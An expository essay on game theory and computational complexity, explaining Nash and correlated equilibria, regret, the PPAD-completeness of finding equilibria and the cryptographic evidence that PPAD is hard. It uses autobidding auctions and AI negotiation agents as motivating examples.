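# Equilibria that exist but cannot be found: computation, learning and the prediction of interacting AI agents

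## Games, equilibria and what it means to find one

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations where each participant's result depends on what the others do. Its best-known concept is the Nash equilibrium, a choice of behaviour for each participant such that nobody gains by changing only their own. John Nash proved around 1950 that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden (2008), in *Computing correlated equilibria in multi-player games*, call it the standard notion of rationality in the field, and much of economics consists of working out a model's equilibria and treating them as predictions. Nash's theorem does not provide a way to find an equilibrium, either for the person making the prediction or for the participants themselves. This has become a practical problem now that many of the participants are programs.

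Online advertising is a working example. Many advertisers no longer set their own bids. *Chaos in Autobidding Auctions* (Anagnostides, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) describes how an advertiser gives an automated bidder a broad constraint, commonly a minimum value per dollar spent, and the bidder then competes across many auctions on the advertiser's behalf. *Optimal Type-Dependent Liquid Welfare Guarantees for Autobidding Agents with Budgets* (2025) cites an estimate that such bidders handle more than 80% of online advertising traffic. Theorists usually describe each bidder by a single number. *Complexity of Autobidding Equilibria in GSP Sponsored Shopping* (2026) defines "uniform bidding" as picking one multiplier and bidding that multiple of the true value on every item.

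Suppose three shoe retailers run such bidders in the same auctions, and the winner of each advertising slot pays the second-highest bid. Retailer A's bidder raises its multiplier. B now pays more for the slots it still wins, so its return per dollar falls below target and it lowers its multiplier. That makes A's slots cheaper, so A can raise its multiplier again, while C reacts to both. Someone at the advertising platform, at a regulator or in a retailer's finance department has to predict the resulting prices. Anagnostides and colleagues ask whether competing autobidders converge to an equilibrium and, if they don't, what they do in the long run.

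Companies and individuals are also starting to let AI agents negotiate for them. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) reports that companies' agents already negotiate supplier contracts. In Anthropic's experiment *Project Deal* (2026), agents built on the company's Claude models bought and sold belongings for 69 of its employees, each of whom had their own agent. The agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, with no human intervention once trading had begun. Results depended on which models met. The same broken bicycle went from the same seller to the same buyer for $65 when a stronger model sold it and for $38 when a weaker one did. In a follow-up, *Project Swap* (2026), agents traded books, and Anthropic re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions.

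Re-running the market is a good way to predict it, but this requires a copy of everybody's agent, and a retailer has only its own. Calculating an equilibrium requires knowing only what each participant can do and what each outcome is worth to each of them.

### Matching pennies

A game in this sense has a set of players, a finite list of actions for each, and a payoff table that gives every player a number for every combination of actions. The standard small example is matching pennies. Two players each turn a coin to heads or tails in secret. Matcher gets 1 if the coins agree, Mismatcher gets 1 if they differ, and the loser gets 0. (Matcher's payoff comes first in each cell.)

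| | Mismatcher: heads | Mismatcher: tails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Matcher: heads | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Matcher: tails | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

A best response is an action that maximizes a player's payoff, given what the others do. If Matcher shows heads, Mismatcher's best response is tails. Matcher's best response to tails is tails, Mismatcher's best response to that is heads, and the cycle continues through all four cells, so no pair of fixed actions is stable.

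Players can instead randomize by using a mixed strategy, which is a probability distribution over a player's actions. If Mismatcher shows heads with probability q, Matcher expects a payoff of q from heads and 1 − q from tails. Heads is better for Matcher when q is above 1/2, tails is better when q is below 1/2, and both give the same expected payoff when q is exactly 1/2. If Matcher shows heads with probability p, Mismatcher expects 1 − p from heads and p from tails. The only pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by deviating is p = q = 1/2, where each expects a payoff of 1/2.

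That pair of strategies is the game's only Nash equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium is a choice of mixed strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by deviating alone. Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, proved that every finite game has at least one. Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou (2009), in *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium*, use an equivalent condition that is often easier to check: each player puts positive probability only on best responses. When Mismatcher plays heads with probability 1/2, every strategy earns Matcher 1/2, including always playing heads, so Matcher gains nothing by mixing evenly. The equilibrium still requires Matcher's even mix, because Mismatcher could gain by deviating if Matcher used any other.

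Exact equilibria can be awkward to write down. Nash's worked example is a three-player poker game with only high and low cards. In its single equilibrium, the first player opens on a high card with probability (21 − √321)/10, an irrational number of about 0.308. Computer scientists therefore usually ask for an ε-approximate equilibrium, a choice of strategies in which no player can gain more than ε by deviating alone, with payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Suppose both players in matching pennies show heads 60% of the time. The coins match with probability 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52, which is Matcher's expected payoff. Matcher could get 0.6 by always showing heads, a gain of 0.08. Mismatcher earns 0.48 and could get 0.6 by always showing tails, a gain of 0.12, so the pair of strategies is a 0.12-approximate equilibrium.

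Players may have little to gain by switching strategies even when they are far from any exact equilibrium, as Daskalakis and colleagues warn. Suppose a single player chooses between payoffs of 1 and 0.99. Always taking 0.99 is a 0.01-approximate equilibrium, but in the exact equilibrium the player never takes it. Daskalakis and colleagues mostly use a stricter, "well-supported" version, in which every action a player uses must earn within ε of the best one. When both coins show heads 60% of the time, Matcher plays tails with probability 0.4, although tails earns 0.4 and heads earns 0.6, so the stricter version needs ε = 0.2. A fast procedure converts the looser kind of approximate equilibrium into the stricter kind, but with a larger ε.

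### Two cars at a crossing

In matching pennies one player's gain is the other's loss. Most commercial situations also leave room for coordination, and for those theorists have looser kinds of equilibrium. Two cars approach a crossing, and each can stop or go. These payoffs come from lecture notes by Barakat (2025), in *Learning (Coarse)-Correlated Equilibria in General-Sum Games*:

| | Car B stops | Car B goes |
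| --- | --- | --- |
| Car A stops | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Car A goes | 1, 0 | −5, −5 |

The game has three Nash equilibria. In two of them, one car always goes and the other always waits. In the third, each car stops with probability 5/6, because then going has an expected payoff of 5/6 × 1 − 1/6 × 5 = 0, the same as stopping. Each car's expected payoff is therefore zero, and the cars crash one time in 36. A complete list of the equilibria doesn't tell us which one a given pair of cars will play, a problem called equilibrium selection.

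The drivers would like each to go half the time and never both at once. Roth (2017) points out in *Correlated Equilibria* that players who randomize independently cannot produce this pattern. A traffic light can produce it by choosing with equal chance between "A goes, B stops" and the reverse. A driver who sees "go" knows the other has "stop", and gets 1 by obeying and 0 by stopping. A driver who sees "stop" gets 0 by obeying and −5 by going. The light's distribution of recommendations is therefore a correlated equilibrium, meaning a joint distribution of recommended actions in which no player gains by disobeying after seeing its own recommendation.

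A coarse correlated equilibrium is a joint distribution that meets a weaker condition: no player gains by committing to one fixed action before seeing any recommendation. Following the light earns a driver 1/2 on average. Always stopping earns 0, and always going earns 1/2 × 1 − 1/2 × 5 = −2, so the light is a coarse correlated equilibrium.

With two actions per player the two tests are equivalent, since a commitment to "always go" departs from the advice only when the advice is "stop". Roth uses a third action to separate them. Two players choose A, B or C. If both choose A, or both B, each earns 1. If one chooses A and the other B, each loses 1. If only one chooses C, both get 0, and if both choose C, each loses 1.1. A device picks A, B or C with equal probability and recommends it to both players. Obeying earns 0.3 on average, always playing A or always playing B earns 0, and always playing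 C loses, so the device passes the coarse test. But a player told to play C knows that the other player was told the same, and would get 0 instead of −1.1 by switching to A. Coarse correlated equilibria can therefore contain advice that a player would reject on hearing it, which makes them a loose basis for prediction. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium and every correlated equilibrium is a coarse one, so each broader concept rules out less.

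Regret applies the coarse test to a record of actual play. It is how much more a player would have earned by playing its best fixed action throughout, with the others' actions unchanged. Suppose a car stops at all ten of its meetings with another car, which stops nine times and goes once. The first car earns 0. Always going would have earned it 9 − 5 = 4, so its regret is 4, or 0.4 per meeting. If the other car had gone twice, always going would have lost 2, and the first car's regret would be 0. A no-regret learner drives its average regret per round to zero. If no player has positive regret over a record of play, a round drawn at random from that record is a coarse correlated equilibrium.

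### What makes a problem hard

The calculations so far can be done by hand. For larger games, we need to measure how fast the work grows, which computer scientists do by relating an algorithm's number of steps to the length n of its input. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the steps grow no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. At n = 100, an algorithm that needs n² steps takes 10,000, while one that needs 2ⁿ takes about 1.3 × 10³⁰, or some 40 trillion years at a billion steps a second. Researchers compare problems using reductions. A reduction from problem A to problem B is a fast procedure that turns any instance of A into an instance of B, and any solution of the B instance back into a solution of the original. A fast algorithm for B would then give a fast one for A. A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it.

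This kind of hardness is relative, because nobody has proved that the problems relevant to equilibria take a long time to solve. The reason to believe they do is that researchers have tried for decades to find efficient algorithms for many of them, according to a 2009 magazine article by the same three authors, also titled *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium*. Hardness also describes only the worst case, and a hard problem can have many easy instances.

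Finding a Nash equilibrium is a total search problem, meaning that every instance has a solution and the task is to find one. Factoring whole numbers is another. The guarantee that a solution exists may come from a nonconstructive proof, which shows that something exists without giving a method for finding it. For example, suppose a program assigns a 99-bit label to every 100-bit string. Two strings must share a label because there are twice as many strings as possible labels, but this argument doesn't identify which two. Nash's proof, which uses a fixed-point theorem from topology, is also nonconstructive.

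An exhaustive search can still find an approximate equilibrium. Daskalakis and colleagues note that a fine enough grid over the possible mixed strategies always contains one, so testing every point will find it. But the grid can have far too many points to test. A single player with 100 actions has about 4.5 × 10⁵⁸ mixed strategies even if all the probabilities are whole percentages.

### How large games get

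The payoff table grows exponentially with the number of players, which is a problem even before the search for an equilibrium begins. Fifty agents with two actions each can produce 2⁵⁰ combinations of actions. The table has one entry for each agent in each combination, so it has 50 × 2⁵⁰, or about 5.6 × 10¹⁶, entries. At eight bytes per entry, it would take up about 450 petabytes.

Large games are usually described more compactly than that. An auction can be described by the rule that determines the winners and prices from the bids. Other games have a short description because most players don't affect each other directly. In a graphical game, each player is a point in a network, and its payoff depends only on its own action and its neighbours' actions. If each of the fifty agents has three neighbours, each agent's payoffs need 2⁴ = 16 numbers, and the whole game needs 800.

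Polynomial time is measured relative to the size of the input, so whether an algorithm qualifies depends on how the game is described. An algorithm that takes steps in proportion to the 5.6 × 10¹⁶ entries of the full payoff table counts as fast if that table is the input, but not if the input is the 800-number version and the algorithm has to write out the table first.

### Calculating, predicting, learning

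Agents can come to play an equilibrium in several ways, each with its own obstacle. An analyst or a central program can calculate it and either tell the agents what to do or announce it as a forecast. The agents can reason their way to it, each predicting what the others will do and responding. Or they can adjust to the results of each round until their behaviour stops changing.

The obstacle to calculating an equilibrium is time. Daskalakis and colleagues argue that this should worry a forecaster even if the agents never attempt the calculation: "if your laptop can't find it, then, probably, neither can the market." A market of bidding programs is itself a computation, so if it reliably reached equilibrium within a day, anyone could find the equilibrium by simulating the market for a day. The argument is strongest when the agents are software, though it applies only to markets whose games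 are among the hard instances. Researchers describe this difficulty using PPAD, a class of search problems that always have a solution.

Suppose Matcher and Mismatcher are programs, and each runs the other's code to predict its move before choosing a best response. Matcher runs Mismatcher, which runs Matcher, and so on, so neither ever gets a prediction. A cleverer program might avoid this loop. The general question of computability is whether any program can predict opponents that are also predicting it. If none can, faster hardware won't help. Reflective oracles are one way to make such predictions consistent in theory. They are hypothetical devices that answer questions about programs that can themselves consult the oracle.

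The autobidders do neither of these things. They raise or lower a multiplier according to recent results, and agents that learn this way may circle an equilibrium without settling on it. In matching pennies, if Mismatcher leans towards heads, Matcher shifts towards heads. Mismatcher then shifts towards tails, and Matcher follows. An analyst can find the equilibrium of this game with two lines of algebra and still be wrong about what the two programs will be doing at any given moment.

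## From Nash's existence proof to PPAD-hardness

Nash's 1951 proof starts from a rule for adjusting strategies and shows that the rule must leave some combination of strategies unchanged. An action's gain is how much more it would earn than the player's current mix, or zero if it would earn no more. The rule adds each action's gain to its probability, then divides by the new total so that the probabilities again sum to 1. An action with probability p and gain g therefore gets the new probability (p + g)/(1 + G), where G is the total gain across that player's actions. All players adjust at the same time.

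Suppose again that both players in matching pennies show heads 60% of the time. Matcher would gain 0.08 by always playing heads, and Mismatcher would gain 0.12 by always playing tails. The other two actions have no gain. Matcher's probability of heads rises to 0.68/1.08, about 0.63, and Mismatcher's falls to 0.6/1.12, about 0.54.

Any combination of strategies that this map doesn't move is a Nash equilibrium. A player's current payoff is an average over the actions in its mix, so at least one of those actions earns no more than the average and has zero gain. The map changes that action's probability from p to p/(1 + G). If the probability stays the same, G must be zero, so no action would earn the player more than it gets now.

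Such a combination exists because of a theorem in topology by L. E. J. Brouwer. Any continuous map from a closed, bounded, convex set to itself has a fixed point, a point that the map does not move. A set is convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its points. The possible combinations of mixed strategies form such a set, and Nash's map is continuous because small changes in strategies cause only small changes in gains, so the theorem applies.

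Applying the map repeatedly doesn't generally lead to the fixed point. In matching pennies, if Matcher starts at 51% heads and Mismatcher at 50%, one step leaves Matcher in place and moves Mismatcher to about 49.5%, which puts the pair 12% further from equilibrium. Later steps move the pair away at about the same rate while it is still close to equilibrium.

### Walking through a coloured triangle

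Brouwer's original proof gives no method for finding the fixed point. A later proof does, and it is easiest to see on a triangle. Each point of the triangle stands for three non-negative numbers that sum to 1, such as one player's probabilities for three actions. At each corner, one number is 1 and the others are 0. Cut the triangle into small triangular cells and colour every grid point 1, 2 or 3. A point can have colour i only if its i-th number is positive and the map doesn't increase that number. At least one colour is always allowed, because the numbers still sum to 1 after the map is applied, so the positive ones can't all increase.

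Under this rule, corner 1 gets colour 1, because only its first number is positive. Colour 3 never appears on the side from corner 1 to corner 2, because the third number is zero there. The same reasoning applies to the other corners and sides.

Suppose that some cell has corners of all three colours. Then each of the three numbers fails to rise at one of those corners. Let δ be the size of the cell, measuring distance by the largest difference in any of the three numbers, and suppose that the map sends any two points to points at most K times as far apart. Every point in the cell is within δ of each corner, so no number rises by more than (K + 1)δ anywhere in the cell. Since the total is constant, no number falls by more than 2(K + 1)δ. Every point in the cell is therefore an approximate fixed point when δ is small.

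Sperner's lemma guarantees that a cell with all three colours exists whenever the corners and sides obey the rules above. Here is a triangle with four cells to a side:

```
            1
          2   1
        2   2   1
      2   2   1   3
    2   2   3   3   3
```

We can treat every edge between a 1 and a 2 as a door. The only doors on the outside are on the left side, and this triangle has just one, at the top. The walk enters there. The first cell has corners 1, 2 and 1, so it has exactly one other door, between the 2 and the 1 in the second row. That door leads to a cell with corners 2, 1 and 2, which also has one other door. The walk continues through cells with corners 1-2-1, 2-1-1 and 2-2-1. It stops in the sixth cell, which has corners 2, 1 and 3 and touches the middle of the bottom row.

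The general proof follows the same walk. A cell with a door has two doors if its third corner is another 1 or 2, and one door if its third corner is a 3. Anyone who enters a cell therefore either has found all three colours or has one other door to leave by. The walk can't return to a cell it has already crossed, because that cell would need a third door. There are finitely many cells, so the walk must stop in a three-coloured cell or leave the triangle through another door on the left side. The colours on that side start at 1 and end at 2, so they change an odd number of times, and each change is a door. Each walk that leaves the triangle uses two of these doors, so at least one door is left over, and the walk from that door ends in a three-coloured cell.

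The walk always ends, but it can be very long. Cutting each side into N parts makes N² cells, and some colourings force the walk through a large share of them. Each extra binary digit of accuracy doubles N, so twenty digits give about 1.1 trillion cells. Games with more players or actions need more dimensions, and each added dimension multiplies the number of cells by roughly N.

Each step takes little computation, however. The walker finds the next cell by evaluating the map at the corners of the current one, without drawing the whole triangulation. The walker can also tell forwards from backwards without remembering the route. In the example, a walker going forwards has the 1 on the left at every door.

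### END-OF-A-LINE

Christos Papadimitriou restated this argument without geometry in the early 1990s. An instance of the resulting problem, END-OF-A-LINE, consists of two circuits, S for successor and P for predecessor, each of which maps an n-bit string to an n-bit string. The 2ⁿ strings are the points of a directed graph. An arrow runs from u to a different point v exactly when S(u) = v and P(v) = u. Each point therefore has at most one arrow in and one arrow out, so the graph consists of paths, closed loops and isolated points. The string of all zeros has an arrow out and none in. The task is to find another point with exactly one arrow, either in or out.

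A solution must exist, since the path from the starting point can't branch, rejoin itself or go on for ever. Checking a proposed solution takes a few evaluations of the circuits. Finding one seems to require following a path. With n = 80, the circuits might have a few thousand gates, while the path can have up to 2⁸⁰ points. Visiting that many points at a billion a second would take about 38 million years.

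Any other end is a valid solution, even if its path doesn't contain the starting point. Researchers believe that finding the end of the starting point's own path is much harder. That problem is as hard as any that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

PPAD ("polynomial parity argument" on directed graphs) is the class of total search problems that reduce to END-OF-A-LINE. A PPAD-hard problem that is also in PPAD is called PPAD-complete. The steps above show that finding an ε-approximate equilibrium is in PPAD. Nash's map turns the game into a fixed-point problem, and the colouring turns that problem into a walk. The cells are the points of the graph, and S and P compute the next and previous cells. If the outer side has several doors, the magazine version of *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium* adds a strip of grid points outside it so that only one remains.

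### Why equilibria are not NP-complete

Researchers usually show that a search problem is hard by proving it NP-complete. NP contains the problems whose solutions are quick to check, and its standard hard problem is SAT, which involves finding true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula or reporting that there are none. This method is hard to apply to finding a Nash equilibrium because every finite game has one, so "there are none" is never the right answer.

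If SAT reduced to finding a Nash equilibrium, the reduction would turn any formula into a game, and any equilibrium of that game back into either a satisfying assignment or the answer "none". Even the game for an unsatisfiable formula would have an equilibrium, by Nash's theorem. That equilibrium would be a short proof that the formula has no solution, because anyone could check that it is an equilibrium, convert it, and get the answer "none". Every unsatisfiable formula would then have a short proof, which would imply that NP = coNP. Complexity theorists think this is very unlikely.

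Nimrod Megiddo's argument applies to every total search problem whose solutions are quick to check. Megiddo and Papadimitriou named the class of these problems TFNP, but it is awkward to work with. The journal version of *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium* explains that no procedure can decide in general whether a program defines a problem with a solution for every instance, and classes defined by such a promise tend to have no complete problems. Researchers therefore sort total problems by the argument that proves a solution exists. For example, the problem with 99-bit labels in the previous section belongs to a class called PPP because the pigeonhole principle guarantees its solution.

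Nash's theorem guarantees that an equilibrium exists, but not that one exists with a particular property. Deciding whether a game has an equilibrium with at least a given total payoff, or one in which a given action has positive probability, is NP-complete.

### Games that do arithmetic

Membership in PPAD limits how hard equilibria can be to find. In 2006 Daskalakis and colleagues proved that finding them is also PPAD-hard. They showed that a game can encode any instance of END-OF-A-LINE, so a fast method for finding equilibria would give a fast method for every problem in PPAD. Their reduction converts a graph into a continuous map, then converts the map into a game.

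They first draw the graph inside a cube. Each point of the graph gets two sites near the cube's edges, and each arrow becomes a thin line of grid points between sites. The map pushes every grid point in one of four directions, each again matched to a colour. Most of the cube has a single colour, and the other colours run along the lines. All four colours meet only where a path ends. The four pushes can cancel only near those places, so every approximate fixed point reveals the end of a path. Although the cube contains exponentially many lines, the map is quick to evaluate, because S and P determine whether a line passes through any given spot.

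In three dimensions, the lines have room to avoid each other. Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng later drew them in a flat square, where lines have to cross. At each crossing, they reconnect the pieces so that the two lines turn away from each other. Kontogiannis, Panageas and colleagues (2026), in *Finding a Positive Index Nash Equilibrium is PPADS-Complete*, reuse this technique and note that reconnecting the lines may change which start leads to which end, but never creates or destroys an end. The construction still works because any end solves the problem.

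The next step is a game that evaluates the map. Each player has two actions, stop and go, and the probability of "go" serves as a number between 0 and 1. Small groups of players then do the arithmetic. In a group that adds, x and y hold the inputs, z holds the output, and w sits between them:

| | w's payoff | z's payoff if z stops | z's payoff if z goes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| w stops | the number of players among x and y that go | 0 | 1 |
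| w goes | 1 if z goes, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0 |

X, Y and Z are the three players' probabilities of going. Player w expects X + Y from stopping and Z from going, and z earns 1 by doing the opposite of w. If Z were greater than X + Y in an equilibrium, w would always go and z would always stop. Z would then be 0, which can't be greater than X + Y. If Z were smaller than X + Y, w would always stop and z would always go. Z would then be 1, which is possible only if X + Y is greater than 1. So in every equilibrium Z equals X + Y, or 1 if the sum is greater than 1. With X = 0.3 and Y = 0.4, z goes with probability 0.7, and w stops or goes with equal probability, which gives z no reason to change.

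The operation depends on what w earns by stopping. If w gets half a point when x goes, then Z = X/2. If w gets one point only when x and y both go, then Z = XY, which is the example in the magazine version. The payoffs of x and y don't depend on w or z, so the group doesn't affect its inputs. z can also be an input to the next group, so the groups connect like gates in a circuit.

Comparing two numbers is harder. Suppose a player c gets a payoff of X for going and Y for stopping. Then c goes if X is larger and stops if Y is larger, but any mix is a best response if they are equal. No choice of payoffs can fix this. Suppose some group of players could make c stop whenever X is at least 1/2 and go whenever X is below 1/2. We could then add payoffs that make x copy c. If c goes, then X = 1 and c has to stop, and if c stops, then X = 0 and c has to go. This game would have no equilibrium, which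 contradicts Nash's theorem. Daskalakis and colleagues get around this by evaluating the map at many points close together and averaging the results, since ties spoil only a few of them.

In the complete construction, three players represent the coordinates of a point in the cube, a network of groups computes the point's image under the map, and a final set of payoffs makes the three players match that image. In equilibrium the point must approximately equal its image, so anyone who finds an equilibrium can read off an approximate fixed point and use it to find an end of a line.

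This game has many players, but each one's payoff depends on only a few others. To reduce the number to three, Daskalakis and colleagues colour the players red, blue or yellow so that no two that interact have the same colour, and appoint a "lawyer" to represent the players of each colour. A lawyer with m clients has 2m actions, each naming a client and a move for that client. To keep the lawyers from putting too much probability on their more profitable clients, the construction also has them play a high-stakes generalisation of rock-paper-scissors with each other, which makes each lawyer divide its probability equally among its clients.

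### Two players

A few months after the three-player proof appeared, Chen and Deng proved that two players are enough for PPAD-completeness. Earlier work had suggested that two-player games would be easier, because they have equilibria in rational numbers if the payoffs are rational, and techniques from linear programming apply to them. Chen and Deng noticed that the circuit only has to multiply probabilities by constants, never one player's probability by another's. In a two-player game, each action's expected payoff is a weighted sum of the opponent's probabilities, and weighted sums are enough for adding, scaling and comparing. The full paper by Chen, Deng and Shang-Hua Teng (2009) also covers equilibria that are approximate to within an inverse polynomial in the size of the game.

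So an ordinary payoff table for two firms can encode an END-OF-A-LINE instance, with no circuits or elaborate networks in its description. The difficulty doesn't come from the number of equilibria either. Kontogiannis and colleagues give a reduction where, for suitably written instances, each end other than the starting point corresponds to exactly one equilibrium. A graph with one long path therefore becomes a game with a single equilibrium, which corresponds to the far end of the path. Abheek Ghosh, Paul Goldberg and Alexandros Hollender had found such a correspondence earlier and independently.

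In 1964, long before PPAD was defined, Carlton Lemke and Joseph Howson published an algorithm that follows such a path in two-player games. It looks for a pair of mixes where every action is either unused or a best response. It starts from an artificial point that meets this condition because neither player uses any action. It then exempts one action from the condition and brings that action into play. From then on, there is always one other action that is both unused and a best response, and the algorithm brings that one in next. It stops when the exempt action satisfies the condition again.

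The algorithm solves matching pennies in four steps. It first exempts Matcher's heads and brings it into Matcher's mix. Mismatcher's best response is tails, so tails enters Mismatcher's mix. Matcher's best response to tails is tails, so tails joins heads in Matcher's mix, and its share grows until Matcher is mixing evenly and heads is as good as tails for Mismatcher. Heads then joins tails in Mismatcher's mix, and its share grows until heads is again a best response for Matcher, at which point both players are mixing evenly. The algorithm follows the cycle of best responses from the previous section, but it adds each new action to the player's mix instead of replacing the old one.

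Like the cells in Sperner's triangle, each point along the path has exactly two exits, one of which leads back. Lloyd Shapley showed in 1974 that each end of a path has an index, +1 or −1, and that the two ends have opposite indices. Kontogiannis and colleagues recall that, except in degenerate games, the indices of a game's equilibria add up to +1, so the number of equilibria is odd. In the game of two cars at a crossing, the two equilibria where one car always goes have index +1 and the mixed one has index −1. Lemke and Howson's algorithm, run from its usual start, always arrives at an equilibrium of index +1. Kontogiannis and colleagues prove that finding any equilibrium of index +1 is complete for PPADS, a variant of PPAD in which an end counts as a solution only if it has an arrow in and none out. PPADS contains PPAD, and nobody knows whether the two are equal.

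According to Daskalakis and colleagues, the algorithm appears to be efficient in practice, but Rahul Savani and Bernhard von Stengel constructed games with d actions per player on which it takes exponentially many steps, whichever action it exempts. The number of steps grows at least as fast as 1.43ᵈ, which is more than 10¹⁵ when d is 100. Each of these games has a single equilibrium that uses every action, so anyone who guesses that can find it by solving a set of linear equations. Savani and von Stengel also built games with unequal numbers of actions, where guessing which actions the equilibrium uses takes exponential time on average too. These examples show only that particular algorithms are slow, whereas PPAD-hardness rules out any efficient algorithm, provided that END-OF-A-LINE is hard.

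### Is PPAD really outside P?

Nobody has proved that PPAD is hard. If P = NP, meaning that every problem with quickly checkable solutions is quick to solve, then every problem in PPAD has a polynomial-time algorithm. Even if P ≠ NP, the problems in PPAD could still all have polynomial-time algorithms.

Decades of failed attempts to find a fast algorithm are part of the evidence. This kind of evidence has looked weaker since October 2026, when OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which people had believed for similar reasons. The hypothesis says that 3-SAT, a version of SAT, requires exponential time. But the new 3-SAT algorithms are still very far from polynomial.

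A firmer result covers algorithms that can run S and P but can't look inside them. An adversary can invent the graph while the algorithm explores it, connecting each point the algorithm queries to points that haven't come up yet. Each query uses up at most three new points, so the algorithm can make about 2ⁿ/3 queries without finding a second end. In 1998 Paul Beame and colleagues used arguments of this type to prove oracle separations. They described oracles, black boxes that every algorithm may consult, relative to which PPAD has no polynomial-time algorithm. Daskalakis and colleagues also cite an exponential lower bound for finding fixed points of a map that the algorithm can only evaluate, a restriction that applied to every fixed-point algorithm known when they wrote. These results rule out a large family of methods, but not a fast algorithm for PPAD that exploits how the circuits are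 built, as algorithms for some other problems do.

Cryptography provides a different kind of evidence because it can generate instances that are hard on average. In 2015 Nir Bitansky, Omer Paneth and Alon Rosen described a line in which each point consists of a counter and a tag that can't be computed without a secret key. A program checks the current tag and outputs the next counter with its tag. Nobody can skip ahead without forging a tag, so reaching the end takes exponentially many steps. A standard technique for making computations reversible then supplies the predecessor circuit by storing a few earlier checkpoints at each point.

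The program contains the key, so the construction must hide the key from anyone who has the program. Bitansky, Paneth and Rosen assumed indistinguishability obfuscation, a way to scramble programs so that nobody can tell which of two equally long programs with identical behaviour was scrambled. They also assumed one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and required both to withstand subexponential-time attacks.

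Ruta Jawale, Yael Kalai, Dakshita Khurana and Rachel Zhang replaced obfuscation in 2021 with a better-tested assumption, that learning with errors (LWE) is hard. In LWE, an attacker has to recover n secret numbers from many linear equations modulo an integer q, each with a small random error. The assumption is that for some constant δ above zero, no algorithm solves LWE in time 2^(n^δ). The hard instances are again long lines, where each point records the running total of an enormous count and a short proof that the total is right. Someone who finds another end has either finished the count, which takes too long, or produced a convincing proof of a false total, which the assumption rules out.

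AI systems have since produced several attacks on related problems. The most prominent is a quantum algorithm that Anthropic released on 30 November 2026. It takes quasi-polynomial time, about n to the power log n, to solve certain structured lattice problems, including versions of LWE whose equations follow an algebraic pattern. (A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and recovering LWE's secrets amounts to finding a nearby grid point.) Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that designers add this structure for efficiency, and that the attack gains an advantage only when the structure is far larger than in current standards.

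Jawale and colleagues rely only on the unstructured problem. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, describes generic LWE as apparently unbroken. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement from a group of cryptographers who review such incidents, reports that Anthropic found no better quantum attack on unstructured lattice systems and no better classical attack on mainstream systems, structured or unstructured. Some of Anthropic's other results strengthen the theory behind the unstructured systems. Even a quantum attack wouldn't show that ordinary computers can solve END-OF-A-LINE quickly. Anthropic had also published an attack that a researcher developed with its Mythos Preview model against HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, but HAWK relies on a different lattice problem.

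The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis led to classical attacks too. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), an exposition that Nigel Smart prompted ChatGPT to write, derives one for LWE with small secrets and errors and extends it to unstructured equations. Its running time is roughly 2 to the power N/√(log N), where N measures the size of the encoded problem, which is only slightly less than exponential. For N equal to a million, and ignoring constants, the exponent is about 224,000. An attack running in time 2^√N would have an exponent of 1,000, and even that would not contradict the assumption, since δ could be smaller than 1/2.

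A quantum attack on generic LWE claimed in the summer of 2026 turned out to take exponential time. In August, Bernstein (2026) drew attention to a computer-checked proof by Aparna Gupte, Seyoon Ragavan and Mark Zhandry that the attack's central algorithm, by Simon, has a ratio of computation to success probability of at least 2^(n/9).

The obfuscation argument is now in more doubt than the LWE one. The best-founded construction of indistinguishability obfuscation, by Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai, relies partly on groups built from elliptic curves. The security of those groups depends on discrete logarithms being hard to compute. kjfriedo reports in *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách*, a news item on the Czech site Root.cz, that researchers in Bochum have found a subexponential classical algorithm for discrete logarithms on elliptic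 curves. This result alone changes little, because cryptographers already knew of subexponential attacks on the special curves that obfuscation uses.

Anthropic and OpenAI's joint statement of 5 December 2026 could matter more. The companies announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic and OpenAI, 2026). They didn't name the affected systems, but they excluded the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency. Bitansky, Paneth and Rosen's argument will need obfuscation from another source if the weaknesses extend to the groups that Jain, Lin and Sahai use. The exclusion is mildly reassuring about LWE, because several of the NIST standards rely on structured variants of it, and a fast attack on LWE itself would very probably break them too.

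## How hard approximate equilibria are to find

The hardness results discussed so far cover exact equilibria and approximations whose ε shrinks as the game grows. Real agents don't need that much accuracy. A bidding program may keep its multiplier even if a different one would earn 1% more, and its owner may not care. If approximate equilibria were easy to find for some fixed ε, such as 0.1, in games of every size, PPAD-hardness would matter much less for prediction.

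Daskalakis, Papadimitriou and Aranyak Mehta noticed that an approximate equilibrium with a slack of 0.5 is trivial to find in any two-player game. Their method starts with any action for player A, finds B's best response to it, and then finds A's best response to that. A mixes its two actions evenly, while B always plays its one action. A plays a best response half the time, so it misses out on at most 0.5. B's action is a best response to A's original one, so B can gain by switching only when A plays the other, which also limits the gain to 0.5. In matching pennies, if Matcher's original action is heads, Matcher ends up mixing evenly and Mismatcher always shows tails. This is a poor forecast, since Matcher could win every time by showing tails.

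### Searching through samples

In 2003 Lipton, Markakis and Mehta showed that for any fixed ε, every two-player game has an ε-approximate equilibrium simple enough to find by listing candidates. Their argument starts from an exact equilibrium, which exists by Nash's theorem even if nobody knows it. They draw k actions at random from each player's mix and replace the mix with the sample, so that an action drawn three times gets probability 3/k. The sample roughly reproduces the original mix, as in an opinion poll, so an action that earned 0.7 on average against the opponent's original mix will earn about 0.7 against the sample.

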